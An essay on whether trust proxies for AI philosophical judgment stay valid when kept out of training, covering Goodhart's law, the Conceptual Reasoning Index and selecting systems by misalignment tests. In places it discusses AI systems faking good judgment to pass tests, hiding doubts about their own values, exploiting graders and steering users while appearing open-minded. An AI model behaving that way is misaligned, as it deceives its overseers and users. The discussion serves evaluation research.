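# Whether holding trust proxies out of training keeps them valid

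## What a held-out trust proxy is, and the argument for keeping one

A trust proxy is a checkable sign that people treat as a reason to trust an AI system on some quality they cannot check directly. A held-out trust proxy is one the system's developers keep out of training and use only for evaluation. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers routinely set aside part of their data to test what a system has really learned. It is especially appealing for philosophical advice, where people care about sound judgment but nobody knows how to score it.

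Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on protecting people who will live three centuries from now, and it asks an AI system how much weight to give them. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how many of them there will be, and partly on whether it is good to bring additional happy people into existence or only good to make existing people happy, which philosophers have debated for decades. The government could check a rain forecast by waiting, or a program by running it, but no event of the next three centuries will show that the system gave future people the wrong weight. The government will base its budget on the answer it gets, even though a bad answer may read as thoughtfully as a good one.

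Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has pressed this problem for years, and in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he complained that almost nobody had joined him. He sees difficulties in both training and checking. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, posted by January 2024, he compared philosophy with hands, which image generators of the time kept drawing with four or six fingers. In both cases, good examples were scarce and mixed in with many bad ones. Hands were bound to get easier, because anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, the anatomy is well understood, and developers can always take more photographs. Philosophy is harder to fix because nobody can produce good work quickly and in bulk, nobody has an explicit account of what makes it good, and people have trouble recognising progress. In the comments, Dai worried that AI systems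 might seem to get better at philosophy without really improving. They were then so poor at it that hardly anyone relied on them for it, but many more people might if the systems seemed better, and it could be hard to talk them out of it.

A shortage of examples is only part of why philosophical answers are hard to check. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compared philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its own output, and that has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right. Someone reading the output at a given moment cannot tell whether it will change again. A new counterargument can always reopen a philosophical dispute, whereas a proof settles a mathematical one. Dai concluded that a model trained to imitate human philosophers might match everything they have visibly done so far and still reach different final answers, and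 that nobody would have a good way to know.

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay points out that people know plenty of things they cannot verify, for instance that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. A machine could plausibly have whatever gives humans such knowledge. The essay puts the odds at about 60% that AIs could in principle answer the important moral questions correctly. Even if that is right, the government would still not know whether the system it is consulting can do so. Mistakes may also be slow to come to light. Forethought's *Project ideas* observes that people who have settled into bad views can lose the judgment they would need to leave them, especially where there is little objective standard of correctness.

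### Trusting a system by its signs

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described a way around the problem in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers would start with questions whose answers people know or can find out. They would have AI systems reason by different sets of rules, such as stating one's hypotheses before looking at the data, or asking how one would judge a case if the interested parties changed places, and see which rules lead to right answers. They would keep the set small, because a long enough list of rules could simply contain the answers. Then they would train a system to deceive while obeying the rules, and see whether it succeeds. Rules that pass both tests would deserve some trust, and people could extend them to questions that nobody can check.

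The *target* is sound philosophical judgment, the quality that matters here and that nobody can check directly. Good results on checkable questions are a *trust proxy* for it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests convergence as another candidate, since several differently built systems should tend to agree if they were all getting at the truth.

A proxy is useful to the extent that good and bad systems perform differently on it. In a hypothetical test, examiners write pairs of arguments with the same logical form, such as one for giving people less weight because they are far away in time and one for giving them less weight because they are far away in space. The system must say whether each argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and it passes if its verdicts match across nearly all the pairs. A system that follows the reasoning should pass, while one that is swayed by whether it likes the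 conclusions will often fail.

Suppose that 80% of trustworthy systems pass and only 20% of untrustworthy ones do. The first figure divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, here 4, and it measures the test's *validity*, that is, how much a pass tells people about the target. A ratio of 1 means that a pass tells them nothing. What they should believe after a pass depends also on the *base rate*, the share of trustworthy systems among the candidates before any test. With a hundred candidates the arithmetic is short:

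| Situation | Trustworthy systems that pass | Untrustworthy systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Trustworthy share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 20% | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 4 | 50% |
| Base rate 5% | 4 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 4 | 17% |
| Base rate 20%, after untrustworthy systems have learned to pass | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 1 | 20% |

The first two rows apply the same test to different groups of candidates. In both, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is trustworthy by 4, but the second government still ends up with a system that is probably untrustworthy. In the last row, the test no longer works. Its questions are the same and more systems pass, but a passing system is no more likely to be trustworthy than one picked at random from the hundred.

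Training can produce the situation in that last row. If developers reward a system for matching verdicts, it can earn the reward by acquiring the judgment that produces them, or by learning to spot paired arguments and answer them alike. The proposal is therefore to make some proxies *held-out proxies*, which give no training signal. In the plan that Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder, by contrast, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, developers modify the systems to earn better grades, and the improved systems grade the next generation. Those grades drive the training, so a high grade at the end cannot also serve as a held-out proxy.

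### Goodhart's law

The worry has a name. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular, and attempts to turn it into mathematics came only in recent years. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (The measure in that saying is what the present terminology calls a proxy, and "target" there means whatever people are optimising.)

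Several different things can go wrong under this one heading. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

The simplest form is *regressional*. A developer who picks the top scorer among a hundred systems on a short philosophy test is selecting partly for judgment and partly for luck. In the *extremal* form, pressure on the proxy pushes a system outside the range where the proxy tracked quality. Among human essays, careful qualification may well go with careful thought, but a system that qualifies every clause asserts nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this form is harder to predict, because behaviour changes sharply once the system leaves the familiar range. The *causal* form comes from changing something that is correlated with quality but doesn't produce it. Well-read philosophers cite widely, but adding citations to a system's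 answers does not make it well read. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example, in which informative answers tend to be long, so a system optimised for an automatic grader's score writes longer answers that are no better. The *adversarial* form requires a second party with its own aims, such as a company that learns which signs of open-mindedness the examiners look for and builds a system that displays them while steering users towards the company's preferred view.

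According to Manheim and Garrabrant, choosing among existing systems is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law, but the causal form requires someone to intervene and change how the score comes about. Training is such an intervention, and keeping a proxy out of training is meant to prevent the causal form.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

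A numerical example of the regressional case shows why a second measure helps. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as M = G + error, where G is the true quality. Suppose G and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve across the candidates with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate that scores 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5, because on average half of its score is error. Now give that candidate a second test, M′ = G + error′, whose error is unrelated to the first. Its expected score on this test is 1.5, which matches its expected quality, because picking the candidate for its first score inflates only that score. This depends on the two errors being independent. If both tests reward fluent prose, for example, a candidate chosen for its score on the first will look too good on the second as well.

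### Why machine learning holds data out

Machine learning developers have long kept some data out of training, for reasons unrelated to philosophy. During training, software adjusts a system's internal numbers so that its outputs on a large collection of examples, the *training set*, come closer to the desired ones. A system could do perfectly on those examples by storing the answers, as a schoolchild might memorise last year's exam, so a high training score doesn't show that it has learned. Developers therefore test the system on examples that weren't in the training set.

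They usually keep two such collections. They use the *validation set* to make choices, such as when to stop training or which of a dozen versions to keep. The system isn't trained on these examples, but its scores on them still influence which system they end up with. They don't use the *test set* until they have made those choices, and then they use it to estimate how well the chosen system will do on new examples of the same kind.

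A held-out trust proxy can serve as a test set or a validation set. If developers look at it once, after everything else is settled, it serves as a test set. If they discard systems that fail and keep building until one passes, it serves as a validation set, even though it is never used in training. People who say they "hold out" a proxy may mean either.

A trust proxy also differs from a textbook test set in that it measures what people want only indirectly. A program that recognises birds is tested on labelled photographs of birds, so its score measures the very ability people want. Keeping a trust proxy out of training can ensure that the score accurately reflects how a system does on that kind of question, but someone still has to argue separately that doing well on those questions is a sign of philosophical judgment.

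A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed roughly this. They suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against "held-out human reasoning". The reply, evidently from Dai, was that such checks could miss whole classes of philosophical problems on which the models fail, because nobody has yet realised those problems exist.

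### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on a held-out proxy runs as follows.

1. The proxy was valid at the start: trustworthy systems pass it substantially more often than untrustworthy ones.
2. Choosing systems by their scores on the proxy does not undo its validity.
3. Using the proxy repeatedly does not undo it either.
4. Nothing about the test reaches training.
5. Training on other things does not teach untrustworthy systems to pass.

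Therefore, when a system passes, the pass is still good evidence of sound philosophical judgment.

The conclusion is about the strength of the evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, and not about whether a system that passes is probably trustworthy. With a base rate of 5%, the system in the table probably was not trustworthy, even though it passed.

Only the first premise implies that the proxy has any value, and it is hard to establish. To measure the two pass rates, examiners would first have to sort systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, and the difficulty of doing that is why anyone wanted a proxy. For Shulman's plan, the premise amounts to a claim that good reasoning carries over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks the plan is arguably the best on offer, admits that good reasoning might not carry over. Perhaps success in the sciences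 is mostly a matter of finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics depends on starting from the right intuitions. The same question arises for each existing test of philosophical reasoning.

The second and third premises concern what developers do with the scores. When developers keep or drop candidates according to a score, they put *selection pressure* on the final system, even if no candidate learns anything from the test. Repeated testing can also lead to *adaptive overfitting*, where developers use one round of scores to guide their next choices, and the resulting gains on the old questions may not appear on new ones of the same kind.

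*Leakage*, the subject of the fourth premise, covers any route by which information about the proxy gets into the system's development. Someone might post the questions online, and they might end up in the next round of training data. Other routes are less obvious. Shulman discussed testing AI systems on forecasts of great scientific and political developments, with the outcomes withheld. If developers train a system on whether quantum mechanics would be discovered, and then test it on whether nuclear weapons would be built, the system has partly learned the second answer from the first, even though it never saw a test question. He pointed out that history contains a limited number of independent events of that size.

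The fifth premise rules out *spillover*, a change in the proxy's validity caused by training on something else. Manheim and Garrabrant give a classroom example in which pupils' marks on two tests are correlated, partly because the same general skills help with both. If a teacher then drills every pupil in how to take tests, marks on one test will probably predict marks on the other less well, because the drilling has changed one of the things that linked them. This can happen even if the teacher has seen neither test. Similarly, a developer who trains a system to sound balanced in everyday conversation might change how it does on a hidden test of balance in ethics.

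The premises can fail separately. A test that never tracked judgment is worthless even if nobody has leaked, reused or trained towards it, and an excellent test can quickly lose its value if someone publishes the answers. The premises can also fail by degrees. If training on other things raises the pass rate of untrustworthy systems from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and with a base rate of 20%, a pass raises the chance that a system is trustworthy to 33% rather than 50%. The developers see a pass either way, so they cannot tell from the score alone which premise has failed, or whether any has.

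## Whether tests of philosophical reasoning are valid to begin with

Keeping a test out of training can at best preserve its original validity. Nobody can directly measure how good a system's philosophical judgment is, so test designers rely on observable signs, such as whether the system agrees with experts about an argument or whether it contradicts itself.

### What the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures

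Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three such tests into one score out of 100. They define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where evidence is limited, nobody can verify the answer in practice, and people have to rely on argument. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the rest at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

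| Part | Share of the index | What a system does | What earns a high score | Who made and checked the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions | Ratings that match the experts' | The team collected them from many sources; Emery Cooper rated all but 16 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | Answers that satisfy 567 rules of consistency | Models wrote them; the team checked and approved each one |
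| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers | Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them; Emery Cooper checked them all |

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) rests on the idea that people can often agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) gives the example of a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique almost no credit, since reporting someone's moral belief is not the same as making a moral claim. They gave nearly full marks to another critique,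 which objects that calling all her beliefs true, including the moral ones, is itself a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 (2025) gave the first critique 0.9 out of 1. A reader can see that this score was wrong without having any view on whether facts can establish duties.

The experts mark each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the disputed claim is, how far the critique refutes it, and how good the critique is overall. A short critique takes them about five to fifteen minutes. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a system's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern. The team estimates that even the best possible judge would score about 85, because the experts' marks are noisy.

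ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. For instance, the testers ask one copy of a model how likely a claim is, and another copy how likely it is that the claim and a second one are both true. The second probability should not be higher than the first. DTBench covers decision theory, the study of rational choice, especially cases where someone has predicted what the model will do or where the model interacts with near copies of itself.

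On 10 August 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1 on the whole index. The team puts the ceiling at about 91, the score for a system with 85 on LMCA and 100 on both other parts. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team tentatively expected LMCA to start to saturate within about a year.

Cooper and colleagues do not say that any developer keeps these tests out of training. They built them partly so that developers could improve the ability they measure, and people on the project have already trained a model on LMCA ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how they fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on some of the critiques and tested it on the others. In one version, its error in ranking unseen critiques fell by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053. They hope to develop this into a reward model, an automatic grader whose scores would be used to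 train other systems, and they expect those systems to find ways of exploiting the grader without reasoning any better. LMCA would not be a held-out proxy for a system trained this way. The data are not public, and Redwood Research decides who gets access. For an earlier release, announced in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team was willing to share only about 500 of its more than 1,000 rated critiques. These limits help keep the questions off the open web, but someone with access could still train on them.

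A system might also score well on LMCA without following the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that in the early version of the dataset, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones they had written themselves were almost always strong. A system could therefore do well just by recognising who wrote each critique. In the Qwen experiment, the model's marks hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, which is some evidence against the crudest form of this worry. But some cues, such as a confident tone, could survive rewording. Before the extra training, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the worst model-written critiques, but to only 10% of human-written ones that the expert had marked just as low. Part of that gap may arise because the team had used other models to pick out model-written critiques that were hard to judge.

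### Errors that the raters share

The best evidence on the quality of the LMCA ratings comes from a trial with 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some. They first worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, under instructions not to give way just because others disagreed. By the end, almost all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. The raters even agreed closely on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, as one would hope if they were judging the argument rather than rewarding their own side.

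The raters still disagreed in a few cases. One critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government had removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree. Emery Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, because they differed about how intuitive the comparison was. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' intuitions influenced such scores, and that different raters might have produced different results.

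Discussion can reveal such differences, but if all the raters make the same mistake, nobody raises it, and their agreement looks better than it should. Suppose a fifth of the variance in the marks they agree on comes from shared mistakes that have nothing to do with the quality of the critiques. A system with perfect judgment would then reach a correlation of only about 0.76 with their ratings (0.85 times the square root of 0.8). A system that had also picked up their mistakes could reach 0.85, so the worse judge would get the higher score.

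The index has limited protection against this because it depends on a few people. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of LMCA and checked every question in DTBench, while Oesterheld wrote most of DTBench and also rates for LMCA. Some users of the data rely on even fewer people. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, compares each model with a single reference rater on 747 LMCA critiques.

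*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) shows how lopsided a judge's errors can be. In the game, one person defines a concept and another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong. Drucker and Mahowald had language models play both parts for 20 concepts. For example, one definition said that a game is an activity done for fun, and a model answered with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Another copy of the model then repaired the definition, and the search started again.

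The two researchers, three philosophy graduate students, and Claude Opus 4.5 all judged the same 60 of the counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had produced. On average, the five humans accepted 32% of them, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus disagreed with 108 of the 300 human judgments, and in 96 of those cases it had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

If the human verdicts are right, these counts give Opus a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 as a judge. Opus accepted the counterexample in 84 of the 96 pairings where it was good (88%) and in 96 of the 204 where it was bad (47%). The ratio is rough because there were only 60 counterexamples. Averaging repeated answers from Opus would not help much, since its errors mostly go in the same direction. Judging its own work may also have made Opus less accurate.

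The humans may not always have been right. Four of the five denied that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game. Opus classified it as one on the grounds that people ordinarily describe it as playing a game, which seems a fair point. The humans also agreed only modestly with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of humans scored between 0.10 and 0.38, while pairs of one human and Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46. All five humans came from the same university, so even a unanimous verdict might partly reflect how people do philosophy there.

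One might hope to catch shared errors with a *fresh test*, made up of new questions that the same people write and mark in the same way, and that nobody has yet used for any decision. A fresh test does expose luck, as it did for the candidate in Manheim and Garrabrant's example that scored 3 but had an expected quality of 1.5. Now suppose that half the variance of the error comes from mistakes the raters share and will make again. The candidate's expected score on the second test is then 2.25, but its expected quality is still 1.5. More tests by the same raters would make people more confident in the 2.25 without bringing it any closer to 1.5. To find the remaining error they would need raters who don't make the same mistake, and they cannot know in advance who those are. (Raters can also fall for an answer because it is persuasive, which is a particular danger once systems have learned what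 persuades them.)

### Questions chosen because they have agreed answers

Test designers can avoid some disputes between raters by choosing questions that have a right answer. DTBench does this explicitly. According to Epoch AI, it has another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, which don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers. One of them concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not take a second box containing a thousand. Some philosophers would take just the closed box, because people who do so nearly always end up rich. Others would take both, because taking the thousand can't change whether the million is already there.

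A system could get all 407 scored questions right and still give bad advice about the boxes, if any advice about them can be bad. A government has less need of a philosopher on the questions that the designers can mark than on those they can't. Claude Fable 5 is also close to the maximum score, with 98% right, compared with 40% for random guessing. If trustworthy and untrustworthy systems both score about 98%, the result can't help anyone tell them apart.

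ACCoRD doesn't need agreed answers because it scores only whether a system's opinions are consistent with each other. But a system can be consistently wrong. It might hold, for example, that people three centuries from now don't matter morally, and answer every related question accordingly. Cooper and colleagues mostly present consistency as a way of catching bad reasoning, since people shouldn't trust a system on questions where it contradicts itself. Suppose that 95% of trustworthy systems pass a consistency test and 60% of untrustworthy ones do. Trustworthy systems are then only about 1.6 times as likely to pass, but untrustworthy ones are eight times as likely to fail (40% against 5%). Such a test would be much more useful for ruling systems out than for justifying trust in those that pass.

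Carl Shulman's plan, described earlier, relies on good reasoning carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. LMCA provides a little evidence on whether it does. By 2025 developers were training models to think at length before answering, mainly, it seems, on mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Cooper and colleagues found that this extra thinking made little difference to how well models ranked critiques. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that the skill did not generalise to conceptual questions. Training has changed a good deal since then, so the result may not hold for newer models, but it suggests that developers can't assume good reasoning will carry over.

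Some of what LMCA measures does seem to carry over, because it ranks models much as general tests of ability do. This is partly reassuring, because a test of reasoning on which stronger models did no better would look suspicious. But it also means that a high score might mainly show that a system is capable. The government will probably be choosing among advisers that are all very capable, and it wants to know which of them has good judgment.

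### From judging arguments to giving advice

In LMCA, a system gets one position, one critique and detailed marking instructions. A system advising on future generations gets none of these and has to find the arguments itself, notice which ones are missing and decide what conclusion they support together. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing whether models can write good critiques, in which another model marks each new critique after seeing how the experts marked other critiques of the same position. They hope to add this test to the index, which so far covers only how well models judge critiques.

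One item in the dataset shows how the wider philosophical debate can affect ratings. The position is that selecting a deaf child in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. On these views, the deaf child is not worse off, because a different choice would have meant that child never existed. Many people find these views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. The raters therefore had to decide whether to mark the critique on its immediate appeal or take those objections into account, and they didn't always weigh the two the same way. The government faces the same issue on a larger scale, since its policies will affect which people are born, so it needs an adviser that knows the objections and can explain how much they matter.

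Another weakness of LMCA is that it is scored by correlation, which is unaffected by a constant difference in standards. A system that marks every critique 0.2 higher than the experts do could still correlate perfectly with them. In the Counterexample Game, Opus's and the humans' scores for how important each counterexample was had a correlation of 0.59, which looks respectable, but Opus accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the humans did. An adviser like that might rank objections sensibly and still tell a government to abandon a sound policy because it takes every objection too seriously. The scoring in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* would reflect this difference, because it is based on the size of the gap between the model's marks and the rater's.

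Giving advice also often requires a longer inquiry. When Drucker and Mahowald had a mix of three models continue the game for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. By Opus's grading, accuracy levelled off after the first two repairs, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Opus was lenient, so the true shares were probably lower. The models kept adding exceptions for special cases and seldom found a better definition. All three models are old, and nobody gave human philosophers the same task, so the result is weak evidence of how the newest systems compare with people. But it shows that a system can spot the flaw in a simple definition and still make little progress after that, which a test that stops at the first critique would not detect.

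### Whether agreement with people is the goal

The discussion so far assumes that raters give imperfect evidence of some further fact about which reasoning is good. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that there is always such a fact. In an essay on what he calls "human-like philosophy", he describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, people might ask whether their existing moral views allow medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend those views, but people may still care a great deal that it is done their way. If so, teaching an AI philosophy is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

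On that view, agreement with reflective people is nearly the target itself. If everyone would still hold an opinion after thinking about it as long and as well as they liked, there may be no further standard by which it is mistaken. This would remove part of the problem of shared error and make LMCA's approach look much more promising.

Part of the problem would remain, because a mark given after ten minutes isn't the product of full reflection. In the trial with 52 critiques, Emery Cooper's initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, on a measure that combines the seven scales. After she double-checked most of them, the difference fell to 0.077. So raters can be wrong by their own standards, and a system that copies their first impressions will copy those mistakes. Carlsmith accepts that different people might extend the same concepts differently, so someone has to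 decide whose way of doing philosophy the AI should follow. A few researchers with a shared interest in decision theory and AI safety may not represent the citizens whose budget is at stake. Carlsmith also says that a consensus in ethics feels much less like "ground truth" than the outcome of a forecast does.

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of human-like philosophy, and he thinks the harder part will be getting them to do it when it matters. He sees this as a version of a problem researchers already face with other work that is hard to check, and he believes they can make real progress on it now. He also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. For many purposes, then, a test of modest validity might be good enough. He is more worried about concepts like manipulation, which an AI may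 have to apply in situations that people can't understand and where a mistake could do lasting damage.

His distinction between being capable of good philosophy and being disposed to do it matters for the index because the testers run every model at its maximum effort, on questions that plainly call for careful reasoning. A high score is therefore evidence of what a system can do, but it doesn't show how the system reasons for a minister who has a preferred answer.

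Wei Dai has suggested that alignment training, which is meant to make a system act as people intend, could interfere with philosophical reasoning. He argues that nobody has settled what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it, and some of the possibilities conflict with loyalty to human wishes. If there is an objective morality, for example, an AI should perhaps follow it even where people want something else. A system that reasons well therefore can't be sure that doing what humans want is right, but training rewards it for behaving as though it were sure. Dai thinks the system might respond by adopting the view that there are no objective moral truths, because that view causes the least trouble. It might also profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, or keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

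Dai says he is unsure how much weight to give this argument, and he has no experiment to support it. Someone replied that developers might have one system do philosophical research without acting on it and others carry out instructions, but wasn't certain this would remove the conflict. Cooper and colleagues had a related concern, that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. They found no general decline, since newer models usually judged critiques better than older ones from the same company. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about questions that bear on a system's own loyalties, where Dai expects the trouble. A consistency test could catch a system that is uncertain about all of ethics except its own duties, if the test included questions connecting the two, but it would miss a system that hid its doubts consistently.

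## Whether choosing systems by a test score is like training on the test

Suppose that a test of philosophical reasoning is reasonably valid and that developers never train on it. They build one system after another, discarding each one that fails the test, until one passes. According to the second premise, this pass is as good as any other. One might doubt that, because these developers end up with a passing system for the same reason as developers who train on the test, which is that neither would accept a failing one.

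Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that choosing systems by a test score is very different from training on the test. He was writing about tests for misalignment, where a system has aims its developers did not intend, but his argument applies to any quality that people can test for only indirectly.

### Discarding the failures

His example, which reappears in the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, has developers working through a list of training ideas, only 10% of which lead to a good system. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) On their test, 90% of good systems pass and so do 10% of bad ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 9. If the developers pick ideas at random, every hundred systems will include about 10 good ones, of which 9 pass, and 90 bad ones, of which 9 also pass. Half of the 18 that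 pass are good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(good | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The chance that the chosen system is good is still 50% if the developers stop at the first pass. Since 82% of attempts fail, the chance that attempt k is both good and the first to pass is 0.82^(k−1) × 0.09. Summing over all k gives 0.09/0.18, or 50%. The developers will need between five and six attempts on average.

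Suppose they train on the test instead, by penalising a system whenever it fails. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so a small change to the internal numbers of any bad system that fails would let it pass while staying bad. Training proceeds by small changes that improve the score, so it will probably reach that change long before whatever larger change would make the system good. All hundred systems then pass, but still only 10 are good. MacDermott concedes that this part is a guess about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from his assumptions.

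He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stands on a street corner and asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who comes to the next corner and says that sentence in French. The first person to read it asks ChatGPT for the translation and collects the money, so Bob's winner could be more or less anyone. Alice's question works because passers-by have either learned French or not before she asks, whereas Bob's poster gives people a reason and the time to get the answer some other way.

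How much Alice's method achieves depends on what share of the systems are good and how well the test separates them from bad ones. If only 1% are good, and good ones are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, then a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. MacDermott accepts this. He was answering people who thought that developers who catch a system misbehaving must either halt AI development or train against whatever caught it, and he wanted to show them another option. He also suggests combining several weak tests. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, and a system that passes seven tests with a ratio of 2 has a 56% chance of being good. But developers would need many systems to find one that passes them all. If 80% of good systems and 40% of bad ones pass each test, only about one system in 270 will pass all seven. The errors also may not be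 independent, especially if the same few people wrote all the tests.

### Candidates that succeed or fail together

MacDermott's arithmetic assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Real attempts have a lot in common, since the same company makes them from much the same data, using ideas from people who read each other's work. One reader objected that building trustworthy systems might be easy, so that many of the ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that testing matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that every idea would work even if the problem is easy.

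Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. Any single system still has a 10% chance of being good, and one that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance. But developers who keep trying ideas until one passes will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so the system they end up with has only a 10% chance of being good, the same as if they had not tested at all.

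They went wrong by ignoring their failures. When the candidates are either all good or all bad, a failure by one is evidence against the rest. If one system fails and the next passes, the probability that the second is good is 10%. If two fail before one passes, the probability that the third is good is only about 1%. So anyone relying on a pass needs to know how many systems failed before it.

Reality is presumably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fifth of the ideas work, and otherwise none do. The average is again 10%, and developers who stop at the first system that passes the test get a good one about 35% of the time. That is well below MacDermott's 50%, but much better than the 10% they would get without testing.

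### When training on the test is the better bet

Someone replied to MacDermott in 2025 that his comparison considers only one effect of training on a test, which is that it makes the test less informative. It might also produce more good systems. Bayes' rule holds for any way of training, which one can call R:

odds(good | pass, R) = [P(pass | good, R) / P(pass | bad, R)] × odds(good | R)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the base rate expressed as odds. R appears in both, so a change in how developers train can alter either. Training on the test makes a system that passes more likely to be good if it raises the base-rate odds by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio. The table compares MacDermott's original case with two hypothetical ones.

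| What the developers do | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a pass | Share of passing systems that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test out | 10% | 9 | 1/9 × 9 = 1 | 50% |
| Train on it, and it helps a lot | 60% | 1 | 3/2 × 1 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Train on it, and it helps a little | 20% | 1.5 | 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |

In the second row, the test has become worthless, but the developers are still better off than if they had held it out. In the third row, more systems are good than before, but passing the test is such weak evidence of which ones are good that the developers would have done better to hold it out.

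The reply gives some reasons why training on a test might help a lot. Early in training, a system may be too weak to fake good judgment, so rewarding it for passing might teach it that judgment. If its values then become hard to change, it could keep them as it grows more capable, even though by the end it could easily pass without them. For example, a weak system rewarded for giving matching verdicts on paired arguments might find it easiest to learn to follow the arguments. Training on other tests could do harm. If developers reward systems for admitting very few mistakes, an honest system with small flaws will score worse than a dishonest one that never admits any.

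All this is speculative, and the reply offers no measurements. MacDermott was evidently not persuaded. The disagreement is about what training does, not about Bayes' rule, and here the reply makes a fair point against his assumption that a bad system that fails the test is always close to one that passes. That closeness doesn't settle where training will end up, because the rest of the training objective also pushes the system towards passing or failing. If the rest of the objective strongly favours failing, a small reward for passing may change very little.

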